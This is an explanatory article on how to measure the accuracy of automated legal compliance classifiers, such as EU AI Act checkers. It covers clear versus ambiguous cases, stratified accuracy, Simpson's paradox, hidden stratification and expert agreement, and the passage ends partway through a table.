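# Accuracy on clear and ambiguous cases in automated legal compliance classifiers

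## What compliance classifiers do and what makes a case clear

A legal compliance classifier is a program that reads a rule and a description of a case, then labels the case as complying with the rule or violating it. The rule may be an article of a statute, a regulator's standard or a company's own policy. The case may be a contract clause, a product, a business practice or a planned action. Most classifiers now run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, though simpler ones with fixed questions and branching rules remain common. Evaluators test a classifier on cases that lawyers have already labeled. Its overall accuracy is the share of cases in which its label matches the lawyers' label, called the reference label.

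A compliance classifier's overall accuracy is hard to interpret because it combines clear and ambiguous cases. In a clear case, the law settles the answer, and a classifier that gives a different one is wrong. In an ambiguous case, two good lawyers would disagree, so an answer marked wrong may be one that another good lawyer would have given. Anyone who wants to know which decisions a firm can safely hand to a classifier has to define the two kinds of case and separate them.

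### The EU AI Act and its compliance checkers

People already use software for legal judgments that vary widely in importance. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue, because a new law prohibited library books that depict "sex acts". Online platforms use language models to decide what counts as hate speech. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may become the heaviest users of such software. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that an agent meant to obey the law must be able to judge whether its next step is lawful, since asking a human lawyer every time would make it far less efficient.

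The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a good running example because it is new and long, and many firms without lawyers have to work out what it means for them. The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, imposes disclosure duties on systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other systems alone. According to the European Commission, high-risk systems must have risk management, good-quality data, activity logs, detailed documentation, clear information for the organisations that use them, human oversight, and a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After a change in the law in July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Commission's *Timeline for the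 Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same dates.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 tools for checking compliance with the EU AI Act and chose 12 for close study. Eight are questionnaires, of which six choose each question based on the previous answer and two ask everyone the same questions. Two are chat assistants, the only ones of the twelve that the researchers classed as AI-based. The last two analyse technical material. COMPL-AI converts a language model's benchmark results into scores for particular duties under the Act, and the other compares a model's documentation with a checklist drawn from the legal text. The tools come from companies, non-profits, universities, one hobbyist and the European Commission. One non-profit's questionnaire had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

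Most of the questionnaires and chat assistants ask what the system is for, what field it is used in, where it operates, and whether it handles biometric or other sensitive data. The tools nearly always produce a text report with a risk level and a list of duties. Two also give a compliance score, though users cannot always tell what it is based on.

Ten of the twelve checkers cover the Act's banned practices and its test for high-risk status. Only four or five cover each of the duties that follow from that status, such as record-keeping and human oversight. So most public checkers help users work out which rules apply to a system, but far fewer help them work out whether the system obeys those rules. Researchers have gone further in assessing compliance. AIReg-Bench, for instance, tests whether language models can judge compliance from excerpts of technical documentation.

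The reports are also hard to score. Tao and colleagues collected 48 of them from the eight questionnaires, and on average 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "if so". An evaluator would have to turn that prose into a yes or a no before scoring it. Tao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the twelve tools because they did not establish a legally correct answer for every output.

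### Core and penumbra

The idea that law settles some cases and leaves others open is much older than compliance software. Its best-known version comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it excludes a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that any general word must have a core of settled meaning, made up of standard instances. Around the core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Deduction cannot settle these cases, so "the classifier", who for Hart was a judge, "must make a decision which is not dictated to him".

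A case is clear if the rule and the stated facts determine its answer, even if working it out takes many steps. It is ambiguous if competent lawyers could defend different answers given the same rule and facts.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, attacked Hart's account of the core almost at once. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller denied that this was enough for the ban to apply, because nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller was objecting to the idea that the meaning of words alone could fix the core, and presumably had little quarrel with the penumbra.

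The definition of a clear case given above survives this objection because it depends on what competent lawyers could defend, not on word meaning. They could defend either answer about the truck, so the memorial is an ambiguous case even though a truck is a standard example of a vehicle. This means that nobody can sort cases just by scanning a rule for vague words. Fuller's problem has also become a design problem. Participants in the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues report on asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who holds to the words, or a purposivist, who reads them in the light of their aim. The choice may well change the agent's answer on the memorial, but it should not change the answer on a family car driving across the lawn.

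Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of doubt about a rule, then treat them together. A word may have several separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, or it may have one meaning with an unclear boundary, like "tall". Either can make a case ambiguous in the sense used here. Doubt caused by missing facts is different, because the fault is in how the case was written. If the description reads only "a man brought his machine into the park", lawyers will hesitate, but one more sentence of description would resolve their doubt. Tao and colleagues found that checker reports often hedge without showing whether a fact is missing or the law itself is qualified.

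Hart also complained that the legal realists, American scholars who stressed how uncertain law is, had spent too long on difficult appeal cases and mistaken them for law in general. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, had already seen this danger. Schauer cites Llewellyn's 1930 remark that litigated cases bear roughly the same relation to the whole pool of disputes as homicidal mania does to normal life. A test set built from court decisions is therefore likely to contain many more ambiguous cases than a compliance office sees in an ordinary week.

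### Three cases under one article

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, has both clear and ambiguous applications. Paragraph 5, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

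Suppose a concert hall scans arriving crowds for ticket resellers it has banned, and the system comes with a procedure in which one steward confirms the match and turns the person away. This clearly violates paragraph 5, because two people must confirm the match and the exception for border control doesn't cover a concert hall keeping out resellers.

The case becomes a clear pass under the same paragraph if one fact changes: two stewards, both competent, trained and authorised, must each check the match before anyone acts. It is clear partly because the description is complete. If the description had mentioned only "two stewards", the classifier would have had to guess whether they were trained.

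The ambiguous case comes from paragraph 1, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. In this case, one recruiter reviews software's rankings of job applicants. The recruiter has been trained on the tendency to trust machines too much and can override any ranking or stop the system, but has 600 rankings to review a day and changes about one in a thousand. A lawyer for the software company would argue that the recruiter can do everything paragraph 4 says overseers must be able to do. A lawyer for a rejected applicant would answer that paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks, and that a few seconds per applicant cannot do that. Both arguments are reasonable. More facts about the recruiter's day might strengthen one side, but the lawyers disagree about what "effectively" requires.

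Whether a case is clear can also change over time. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. From the article alone, a lawyer might have argued either way about whether a general notice reading "Services on this website use AI" is enough on a site with many different services. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) now treat such a notice as insufficient on its own. They are less definite about what counts as obvious. As DLA Piper (2026) summarises them, a coding assistant available only to professional developers may qualify, and a chatbot on a consumer helpdesk does not. The guidelines reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it, because they are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice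 has the final say on what the article means.

Legislation can also reverse a clear answer. The National Law Review notes that the July 2026 amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the old text, a recruitment tool clearly had to meet Article 14 in September 2026, but under the new text it clearly does not, so reference labels need to be dated.

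### Clear does not mean easy

A clear case need not be simple, as the AI Act's test for high-risk status shows. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a system whose purpose appears in Annex III counts as high-risk unless, under Article 6(3), it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. But such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of those conditions.

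A case can involve a vague term and still be clear if another provision settles it. For example, a recruitment tool might fall under Annex III and meet one of the four conditions for exemption, but also profile applicants. Profiling is an exception to the exemption, so the tool is high-risk whether or not its risk is "significant". Readers need to reach that exception to get the right answer for the right reason. Someone who stops at Annex III answers "high-risk" correctly but by luck, and someone who stops at the exemption may wrongly answer "not high-risk".

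Checkers do get cases like this wrong. Tao and colleagues report that one questionnaire, the TÜV Risk Navigator, returned "prohibited" as soon as the user ticked real-time biometric identification. The Act's ban covers only remote identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, so the concert hall above would fall outside it. One of the chat assistants labelled one scenario "prohibited" when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and "high-risk", the correct answer, when it ran on GPT-5 (2025). These individual examples don't give an error rate, but the errors came from missing a qualification in the law, not from a disputed reading of it.

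### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose an evaluator gives a classifier 100 cases, of which 20 are violations according to the reference labels.

| | Label: violation | Label: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the case | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Classifier passes the case | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The classifier matches the label in 16 + 72 = 88 of the 100 cases, so its accuracy is 88%. It flags 8 compliant cases (false alarms) and passes 4 violations (missed violations).

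Two further measures concern violations only. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flagged, here 16 of 20, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 just by flagging every case.

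Accuracy alone would hide missed violations. A program that marked all 100 cases compliant without examining them would be 80% accurate but have a recall of zero. A false alarm may take up an hour of a lawyer's time, while a missed violation of the AI Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Lewis Silkin. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which suits few compliance departments.

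All these measures treat the reference label as correct. In an ambiguous case, the label is open to dispute, and a "false alarm" may be a reading that many lawyers would accept. Evaluators therefore often have several lawyers label the same cases and measure how much they agree.

The raw percentage of agreement overstates how consistently two annotators label cases. If nearly every case is compliant, two lawyers who wrote "compliant" out of habit would agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this. It calculates how often the two would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates, then divides their actual agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the rows of the table above are one lawyer's labels and the columns are another's, the two agree on 88% of cases, chance alone would give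 about 66%, and kappa is 0.65. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. It is more flexible because it works for any number of annotators, allows missing labels, and can handle grades as well as yes-or-no labels. On a five-point compliance scale, for example, it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

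Neither statistic identifies the ambiguous cases. A kappa of 0.65 could come from two careful lawyers who disagreed only on ambiguous cases, or from two lawyers one of whom was tired and got clear cases wrong.

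## How overall accuracy combines clear and ambiguous cases

Overall accuracy has the same limitation as kappa. The classifier in the 100-case example matched the reference label 88 times, but that number does not show how many of its 12 errors fell on clear cases.

### A weighted average

Suppose 80 of the 100 cases are clear and 20 are ambiguous. The classifier could have matched the label on 76 clear cases (95%) and 12 ambiguous ones (60%). It could instead have matched the label on 70 clear cases (87.5%) and 18 ambiguous ones (90%). Its overall accuracy is 88% either way, but it makes four errors on clear cases in the first version and ten in the second.

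The general formula comes from counting. The matches on the whole test are the matches on clear cases plus the matches on ambiguous cases, and each of these is the number of cases of that kind times the accuracy on that kind. Dividing by the total number of cases, and writing c for the share of cases that are clear, gives:

overall accuracy = c × (clear-case accuracy) + (1 − c) × (ambiguous-case accuracy)

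With 76 matches in 80 clear cases and 12 in 20 ambiguous ones, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. This is the average of the accuracy in each group, which statisticians call a stratum, weighted by the group's size. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains, such an average always lies between the lowest and highest of the figures being averaged.

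Subtracting clear-case accuracy from both sides shows how far apart the two figures are:

overall accuracy − clear-case accuracy = (1 − c) × (ambiguous-case accuracy − clear-case accuracy)

Overall accuracy equals accuracy on clear cases if the test has no ambiguous cases, or if the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds. Otherwise the two differ, and the difference grows with the share of ambiguous cases.

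Overall accuracy and c are enough to set limits on clear-case accuracy. If all 12 errors fell on the 80 clear cases, clear-case accuracy would be 85%, and if none did, it would be 100%. With 95 clear cases and 5 ambiguous ones, the same 88% overall accuracy allows a much narrower range, from about 87% to 93%, because at most five of the errors could be on ambiguous cases.

### How the case mix changes a ranking

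The next example is invented. Two classifiers take the same test of 700 clear and 300 ambiguous cases.

| | Clear cases matched | Ambiguous cases matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 679 of 700 (97%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 85.9% |
| Classifier B | 637 of 700 (91%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 87.7% |

B's overall accuracy is 1.8 points higher than A's. Out of 1,000 cases, B matches the label on 60 more ambiguous cases than A and 42 fewer clear ones, a net gain of 18. But on clear cases, where no competent lawyer would defend an error, B makes 63 errors and A makes 21. If B were the new version of A, its maker could truthfully announce an improvement even though errors on clear cases had tripled.

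B's lead also depends on the test's large share of ambiguous cases. A is 6 points more accurate on clear cases, and B is 20 points more accurate on ambiguous ones. If c is the share of clear cases, they tie when 6 × c = 20 × (1 − c), which gives c = 20/26, or about 77%. Above that share, A ranks first. At 95% clear cases, which may be closer to a compliance office's ordinary work, A leads by 95.2% to 90.5%, so a firm with that workload would choose the less accurate classifier if it followed the published ranking.

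A tie point like this exists only when one classifier is better on clear cases and the other is better on ambiguous ones. If one classifier is better on both, it scores higher on any test used for both classifiers, whatever the mix of cases.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports similar shifts in ranking among 15 general-purpose language models with published weights, though it sorts questions by subject and not by legal clarity. Between science questions and questions on art and sports, 29.5% of the pairs of models swapped places. When the researchers built a test for a legal chatbot, covering legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B replaced the same company's Qwen3-Next-80B at the top.

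Two models with nearly equal total scores can have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two variants of Meta's Llama-3-70B (2024) that were seven correct answers apart on a test of 5,761 questions. One did better at putting adjectives in their usual order and the other at logical deduction, so their totals are little help in choosing between them for a task that needs only one of those skills. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied 1,000 models on MMLU, a widely used exam covering many academic subjects. They found that the overall ranking follows accuracy outside science and mathematics more closely than accuracy within them. Someone who picked the top 50 models by total score for work that needs heavy reasoning would miss about 22% of the models they would have picked by science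 and mathematics score.

An overall score can also rise while accuracy on one kind of question falls. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models to avoid gender stereotypes and then tested them on questions about other traits. Half of the questions contain enough information for an answer. The other half leave out the deciding facts, so the right answer is a version of "unknown". On questions about physical appearance, the overall accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) rose from 62.8% to 65.7%. Its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 88.2% on the complete questions but fell from 57.6% to 43.3% on those with missing facts, where it more often chose a person without evidence after training intended to reduce bias. Mistral 7B (2023) and Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) also improved overall on the appearance questions, but their accuracy on those with missing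 facts fell by 11.0 and 2.4 points respectively.

Paraschou and colleagues call the questions with missing facts "ambiguous", but each has an agreed right answer, unlike an ambiguous legal case. Accuracy fell on these questions and rose on the complete ones, the reverse of what happens between A and B. The changes still average in the same way. Half the questions are of each kind, so a gain of about 20 points and a loss of about 14 give an overall gain of about 3.

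### Simpson's paradox

A and B were tested on the same cases, but firms often have to compare figures that vendors obtained on different tests. A classifier can then be more accurate on both clear and ambiguous cases and still have lower overall accuracy. Here is another invented example.

| | Clear cases matched | Ambiguous cases matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 91.5% |
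| Classifier Y | 485 of 500 (97%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 83.5% |

Classifier Y is more accurate than classifier X on both clear and ambiguous cases, but its overall accuracy is 8 points lower because half of its test cases are ambiguous, compared with a tenth of X's. If both were tested on X's mix of cases, Y would score 94.3%, which is 2.8 points higher than X. On Y's mix, X would score 77.5% and Y would be 6 points higher.

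This is Simpson's paradox, named after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had pointed out the effect around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of known cases were fatal in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. The totals can reverse a difference that runs the same way in every stratum only if the two groups have different proportions of the strata.

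Paraschou and colleagues describe their result as Simpson's paradox, but it is a large gain outweighing a large loss rather than a full reversal. The test had the same half-and-half mix of cases before and after training, and accuracy rose on one half and fell on the other. Giving every classifier the same test prevents the X and Y reversal, but a gain on one kind of case can still hide a loss on the other.

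The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites simulations in which full reversals turned up in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. That is only partly reassuring, because people choose what goes into a test set and may have good reasons to choose a mix unlike that of real use. For example, a vendor looking for weaknesses will collect difficult cases. Such choices can also affect results in fairness research, where earlier studies had tested language models on sets with equal numbers from each demographic group and each label. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared such balanced sets with random samples and found that the balanced sets gave significantly better fairness results in two-thirds of the comparisons.

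A closer parallel is Crayton's (2026) *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, which tests a program that reads a chatbot's reply about an invented city, film or scientist and labels whether the reply makes an unsupported claim. The program's F1 was 0.669 on 550 replies chosen to include many difficult ones, and 0.916 on 288 replies spread evenly over six chatbots and six prompt wordings. Crayton warns that a sample with extra hard cases can uncover failures but cannot be used to estimate accuracy on the full population.

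A pooled F1 of 0.916 can accompany large differences in false alarm rates between wordings. Across the six wordings, the program's rate of false alarms on innocent replies ranged from 2.6% (one in 38) to 33.3% (seven in 21). These groups are small, and Crayton's statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal, so the figures don't establish that the program was worse with one wording than another.

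The paradox can affect precision even when two classifiers are tested on the same cases. Overall precision depends on the mix of clear and ambiguous cases that a classifier flags, which can differ between classifiers. Suppose one classifier flags 90 clear cases with 90% precision and 10 ambiguous cases with 50% precision, for 86% overall. Another flags 50 of each with 92% and 56% precision, for 74% overall. The second is more precise on both kinds but has lower overall precision because it flags more ambiguous cases. Using the same test set prevents the paradox in comparisons of accuracy, but comparisons of precision still need separate figures for clear and ambiguous cases.

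### Small strata and hidden stratification

Accuracy on a small part of a test can fall sharply with little effect on overall accuracy. In a third invented example, a classifier faces 950 clear and 50 ambiguous cases. It matches the label on 96% of the clear cases and 80% of the ambiguous ones, so its overall accuracy is 95.2%. An update then halves its accuracy on ambiguous cases to 40%. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, to 93.2%. If the update also raises accuracy on clear cases to 98%, overall accuracy is 95.1%, and anyone tracking only that number would miss both changes.

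Clear cases can also be the minority, as might happen in a test set built from litigated disputes, such as judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. If only 5% of the cases were clear, a classifier could get 40% of them wrong and lose 2 percentage points of overall accuracy.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They pointed out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different diseases. If nobody has labelled the subgroups, a high score on the whole label can hide poor results on one of them.

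In one of their examples, a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had a recall of 98.1% across 643 fractures, but 90.0% on the 38 subtle ones. Overall recall is also a weighted average, with each group weighted by its share of the actual positives. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total, so if the model had missed all of them, its overall recall would still have been about 93%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model for detecting collapsed lungs using AUC, which measures how reliably a model gives sick patients higher scores than healthy ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on patients without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already treated and worst on those in most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test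 set were in patients with a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier, less urgent cases.

Medical researchers now commonly call for subgroup testing. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes it as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, still lists hidden stratification among the main sources of error and recommends routinely reporting results by subgroup, with confidence intervals.

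*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that splitting results by recorded information misses failures caused by image features that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have. Similarly, if a legal test set lists each case's article, date and label but not its clarity, an evaluator could report accuracy for each article and still not know how accurate the classifier was on clear cases.

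Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find hidden groups by having an expert label them in advance, looking for patterns in a model's errors, and grouping similar images with a clustering program. Clustering worked well for the chest drains, which appeared in 84% of the collapsed-lung cases in a low-error group and 17% of those in a high-error group. It did not usefully separate the subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays. Labelling in advance depends on the expert thinking of the right groups, and looking through a model's errors can miss rare ones.

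The comparison with medicine is imperfect. A radiologist can see on an X-ray whether there is a drain, but lawyers may disagree about whether a legal case is ambiguous. Even the subtle fractures in the medical study had a correct answer, so a low score on them was a real failure, while a low score on ambiguous legal cases may not be, because those cases may have no single correct answer.

### When a single figure is enough

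A single overall accuracy figure is still useful. A buyer comparing a dozen products can't easily weigh two or three figures for each. A single figure also gives vendors less room to advertise whichever stratum looks best, and nobody has to decide which cases are clear. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* presents evidence against relying on totals but accepts that they remain vital for tracking progress at a high level.

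An overall score ranks models well when the gaps between them are large. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored language models on about half the questions of five well-known benchmarks. They kept the questions that, among models of similar ability, least favoured any one family, such as Llama or Qwen. The rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% swapped on four of the benchmarks. Random selections of the same size typically reversed 11.4% to 25.2% of those pairs, so some of the instability comes from using fewer questions. Zheng and Yang also kept the balance of topics and difficulty fixed. Changing the share of clear cases could disturb a ranking more, as it does with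 A and B.

A firm can use overall accuracy to predict how many errors a classifier will make if the test cases are a random sample of the firm's real work. It does not need to sort the cases, because the sample already contains clear and ambiguous ones in roughly the right proportions. If the classifier matched the firm's lawyers on 92% of a random sample of supplier contracts, and the firm reviews 1,000 similar contracts a month, it can expect about 80 mismatches a month. If the test cases came from somewhere else, the firm would have to reweight the accuracies on clear and ambiguous cases by its own case mix, and uncertainty about that mix would make the estimate uncertain too.

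The prediction holds only while the proportion of clear to ambiguous cases stays the same, and a change in the law can alter that proportion overnight. Suppose a firm uses classifier X, which has 95% accuracy on clear cases and 60% on ambiguous ones, and 90% of the firm's cases are clear. A new statute then comes into force with no guidance on its vaguer terms, and the share of clear cases drops to 70%. X's overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 84.5%, even if its accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged. Official guidance that settled some of the ambiguous points would raise overall accuracy again, also without any improvement in the classifier.

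Even with a stable mix of clear and ambiguous cases, overall accuracy counts every mismatch equally. That is enough for a firm whose lawyers review every decision and which only wants to know how often they will have to change one. But a firm that plans to let the classifier decide clear cases alone needs to know how often it gets those cases wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

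## Sorting test cases into clear and ambiguous

To report accuracy separately for clear and ambiguous cases, an evaluator has to sort the cases into those two groups. It helps to ask first why a case looks doubtful. A term in the rule may have no sharp boundary, the case description may leave out a fact, or lawyers may agree on the rule and the facts but disagree about whether the facts satisfy the rule.

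### Vague terms

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how 78 employees of one large company classified AI systems under the EU AI Act. The employees used an online questionnaire that the researchers derived from the Act and two legal experts checked. Eleven employees applied it to a real system from their own work while researchers watched. The other 67 used it alone, and the software logged their clicks.

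The observed group struggled with the terms "AI system", "safety component" and "direct interaction" with a person. The Act defines "safety component" differently from the EU's Machinery Regulation, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules can misclassify a system without noticing. The European Commission published guidelines on the meaning of "AI system" in February 2025, after the study's data collection had ended. The guidelines exclude some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but don't define that phrase.

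Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the same one, which asks whether any of 20 other EU product laws covers the system and requires an outside body to assess it. A specialist in the relevant product law could often look up the answer, so many of these cases are clear even though engineers find them hard. Some of the observed employees also misread the question on banned practices and considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help. Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how accurate the classifications were or how often two people agreed on one, so their results show where users hesitate but not how many cases are ambiguous.

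A vague rule can also make a language model's output less stable. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models write two kinds of compliance document. One was a digital battery passport, for which a published template lists the fields. The other was a data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for risky uses of personal data but describes only in four general components. Each model wrote each document 20 times at each of four levels of instruction, 800 documents in total. The vaguest prompts left the choice of contents to the model, while the most detailed prompt for the impact assessment listed 21 required items.

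The researchers scored how consistently the same fields appeared across the 20 runs, with 1 as a perfect score. Nearly all the scores for the battery passport were 1.00, whatever the instructions. Scores for the impact assessment ranged from 0.43 to 0.92. GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.49 when the prompt quoted the GDPR and 0.77 when it listed the 21 items. Between the same two prompts, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Ministral 8B (2025).

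These scores are for written documents, and a classifier's yes-or-no answers might be steadier. The exceptions show that unstable output is not a reliable sign of a vague rule. Qwen2.5 7B (2024) scored at least 0.90 on the impact assessment, where the rule is vague, at every level of instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 0.77 at one level on the battery passport, where the rule is precise.

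### Missing facts

Suppose a case reads: "A person agrees to ChatGPT's terms and conditions in order to use it." Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLens*, expect most language models to call this consent lawful under the GDPR. But the description doesn't give the person's age, and consent from a child under 13 living in the EU is valid only with a guardian's authorisation.

To find such gaps, the researchers built a program that splits a law into separate questions and asks a language model to answer them. The model can answer "not sure" or, on most of the multiple-choice questions, "none of the above". Fixed rules then combine the answers into a verdict. They ran the program on 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act cases from an existing benchmark, and counted every "not sure" or "none of the above" as an unknown factor. They tried three models: Llama 3.1 8B (2024), GPT-4o-mini (2024) and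 Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Depending on the model and the law, 98% to 100% of cases had at least one unknown factor, and the average per case was between 5 and 7.5.

Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all the cases in current benchmarks are incomplete, but their count probably overstates the problem. One AI Act question is whether another firm has modified the system in certain ways, and if nobody has, "none of the above" is the right answer. Missing information also matters only if it could change the verdict. GPT-4o-mini flagged unknown factors in at least 99% of the cases under each law, yet it matched the reference label on 92% of the GDPR cases and 88% of the AI Act cases.

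Two graduate students with legal training checked 30 flagged cases for each model and law, and nearly always found the flags plausible. But the three models agreed little on which facts the GDPR cases lacked, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.21. Almost any short description leaves out many facts that could plausibly matter, and different models flag different ones.

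The flags are better at identifying errors for some models than for others. For GPT-4o-mini, the GDPR's Article 6, which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data, was flagged as uncertain in 69% of the cases the model got wrong and 40% of those it got right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were almost equal, at 74% and 75%.

A missing fact can put the reference label in doubt. In one GDPR case, Microsoft updates its privacy policy, informs all users and does not reduce their rights. The reference label is "permitted", but Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers led to "prohibited" because the description gives no lawful ground for using the data. Li and colleagues concede that "prohibited" may be correct. The right label depends on facts missing from the description, so the case belongs in neither the clear nor the ambiguous group until someone adds them.

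Adding facts will not settle every case. Two lawyers could agree on every fact about the recruiter with 600 rankings a day, and on what "effective" oversight means, and still disagree about whether the recruiter provides it. The wording of a case doesn't show whether lawyers would disagree in this way, so someone has to judge whether they would.

### The author's intention and annotators' doubts

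The easiest way to sort test cases is to have whoever wrote them do it. An author can write cases in pairs, like the two versions of the concert hall example, and then say which fact decides each case. But the labels will reflect only what the author had in mind. An author picturing an adult user would label the ChatGPT consent case clear and never notice that the user's age was missing.

Evaluators can instead ask annotators to mark the cases they find doubtful. *ANNOTARES* (2026), a dataset on the logical structure of German statutes, gave its annotators an "unsure" flag for this purpose. Such a flag records how the annotator felt, and even a clear case can feel difficult. The recruitment tool that profiles applicants is clearly high-risk, but an annotator may well mark it as hard because classifying it requires tracing an exception to an exemption. A confident annotator may also fail to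 notice that an ambiguous case can reasonably be read in two ways. Some annotators may ignore the option altogether, as AIReg-Bench's annotators mostly did with its "difficult" mark.

Even among judges, finding a case difficult is a poor sign that judges are evenly split on it. Judges in a small minority tend to rate a case as harder than judges in a large majority do, so a judge who finds a case unusually hard may give an answer that most colleagues would reject.

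### Agreement among experts

A more direct method is to have several experts label each case independently and treat the unanimous cases as clear. This comes closest to the definition of an ambiguous case, which depends on what competent lawyers could defend. Experts disagree often enough for the method to be useful. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French law agreed on only two-thirds of the passages they labelled. But three experts are a small sample of competent lawyers, so they can agree by chance on an ambiguous case.

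Let p be the probability that an expert picked at random would label a certain case a violation. If the experts work independently, all three say "violation" with probability p³ and all three say "compliant" with probability (1 − p)³, so:

probability of unanimity = p³ + (1 − p)³

If the two answers are equally likely, a panel of three experts will be unanimous 25% of the time (0.125 + 0.125). If 70% of experts would say "violation" and 30% "compliant", the panel will be unanimous 37% of the time (0.343 + 0.027). Whenever it is, the case enters the clear stratum, even though 30% of experts would disagree with the majority view.

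Carelessness can cause the opposite error, making a clear case look disputed. Suppose a test has 800 clear cases and 200 ambiguous ones. Experts divide 70 to 30 on every ambiguous case, and each expert gets 5% of the clear cases wrong by oversight. On average, a panel of three would sort the cases as follows.

| | All three agree | Experts split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 686 | 114 | 800 |
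| Ambiguous cases | 74 | 126 | 200 |
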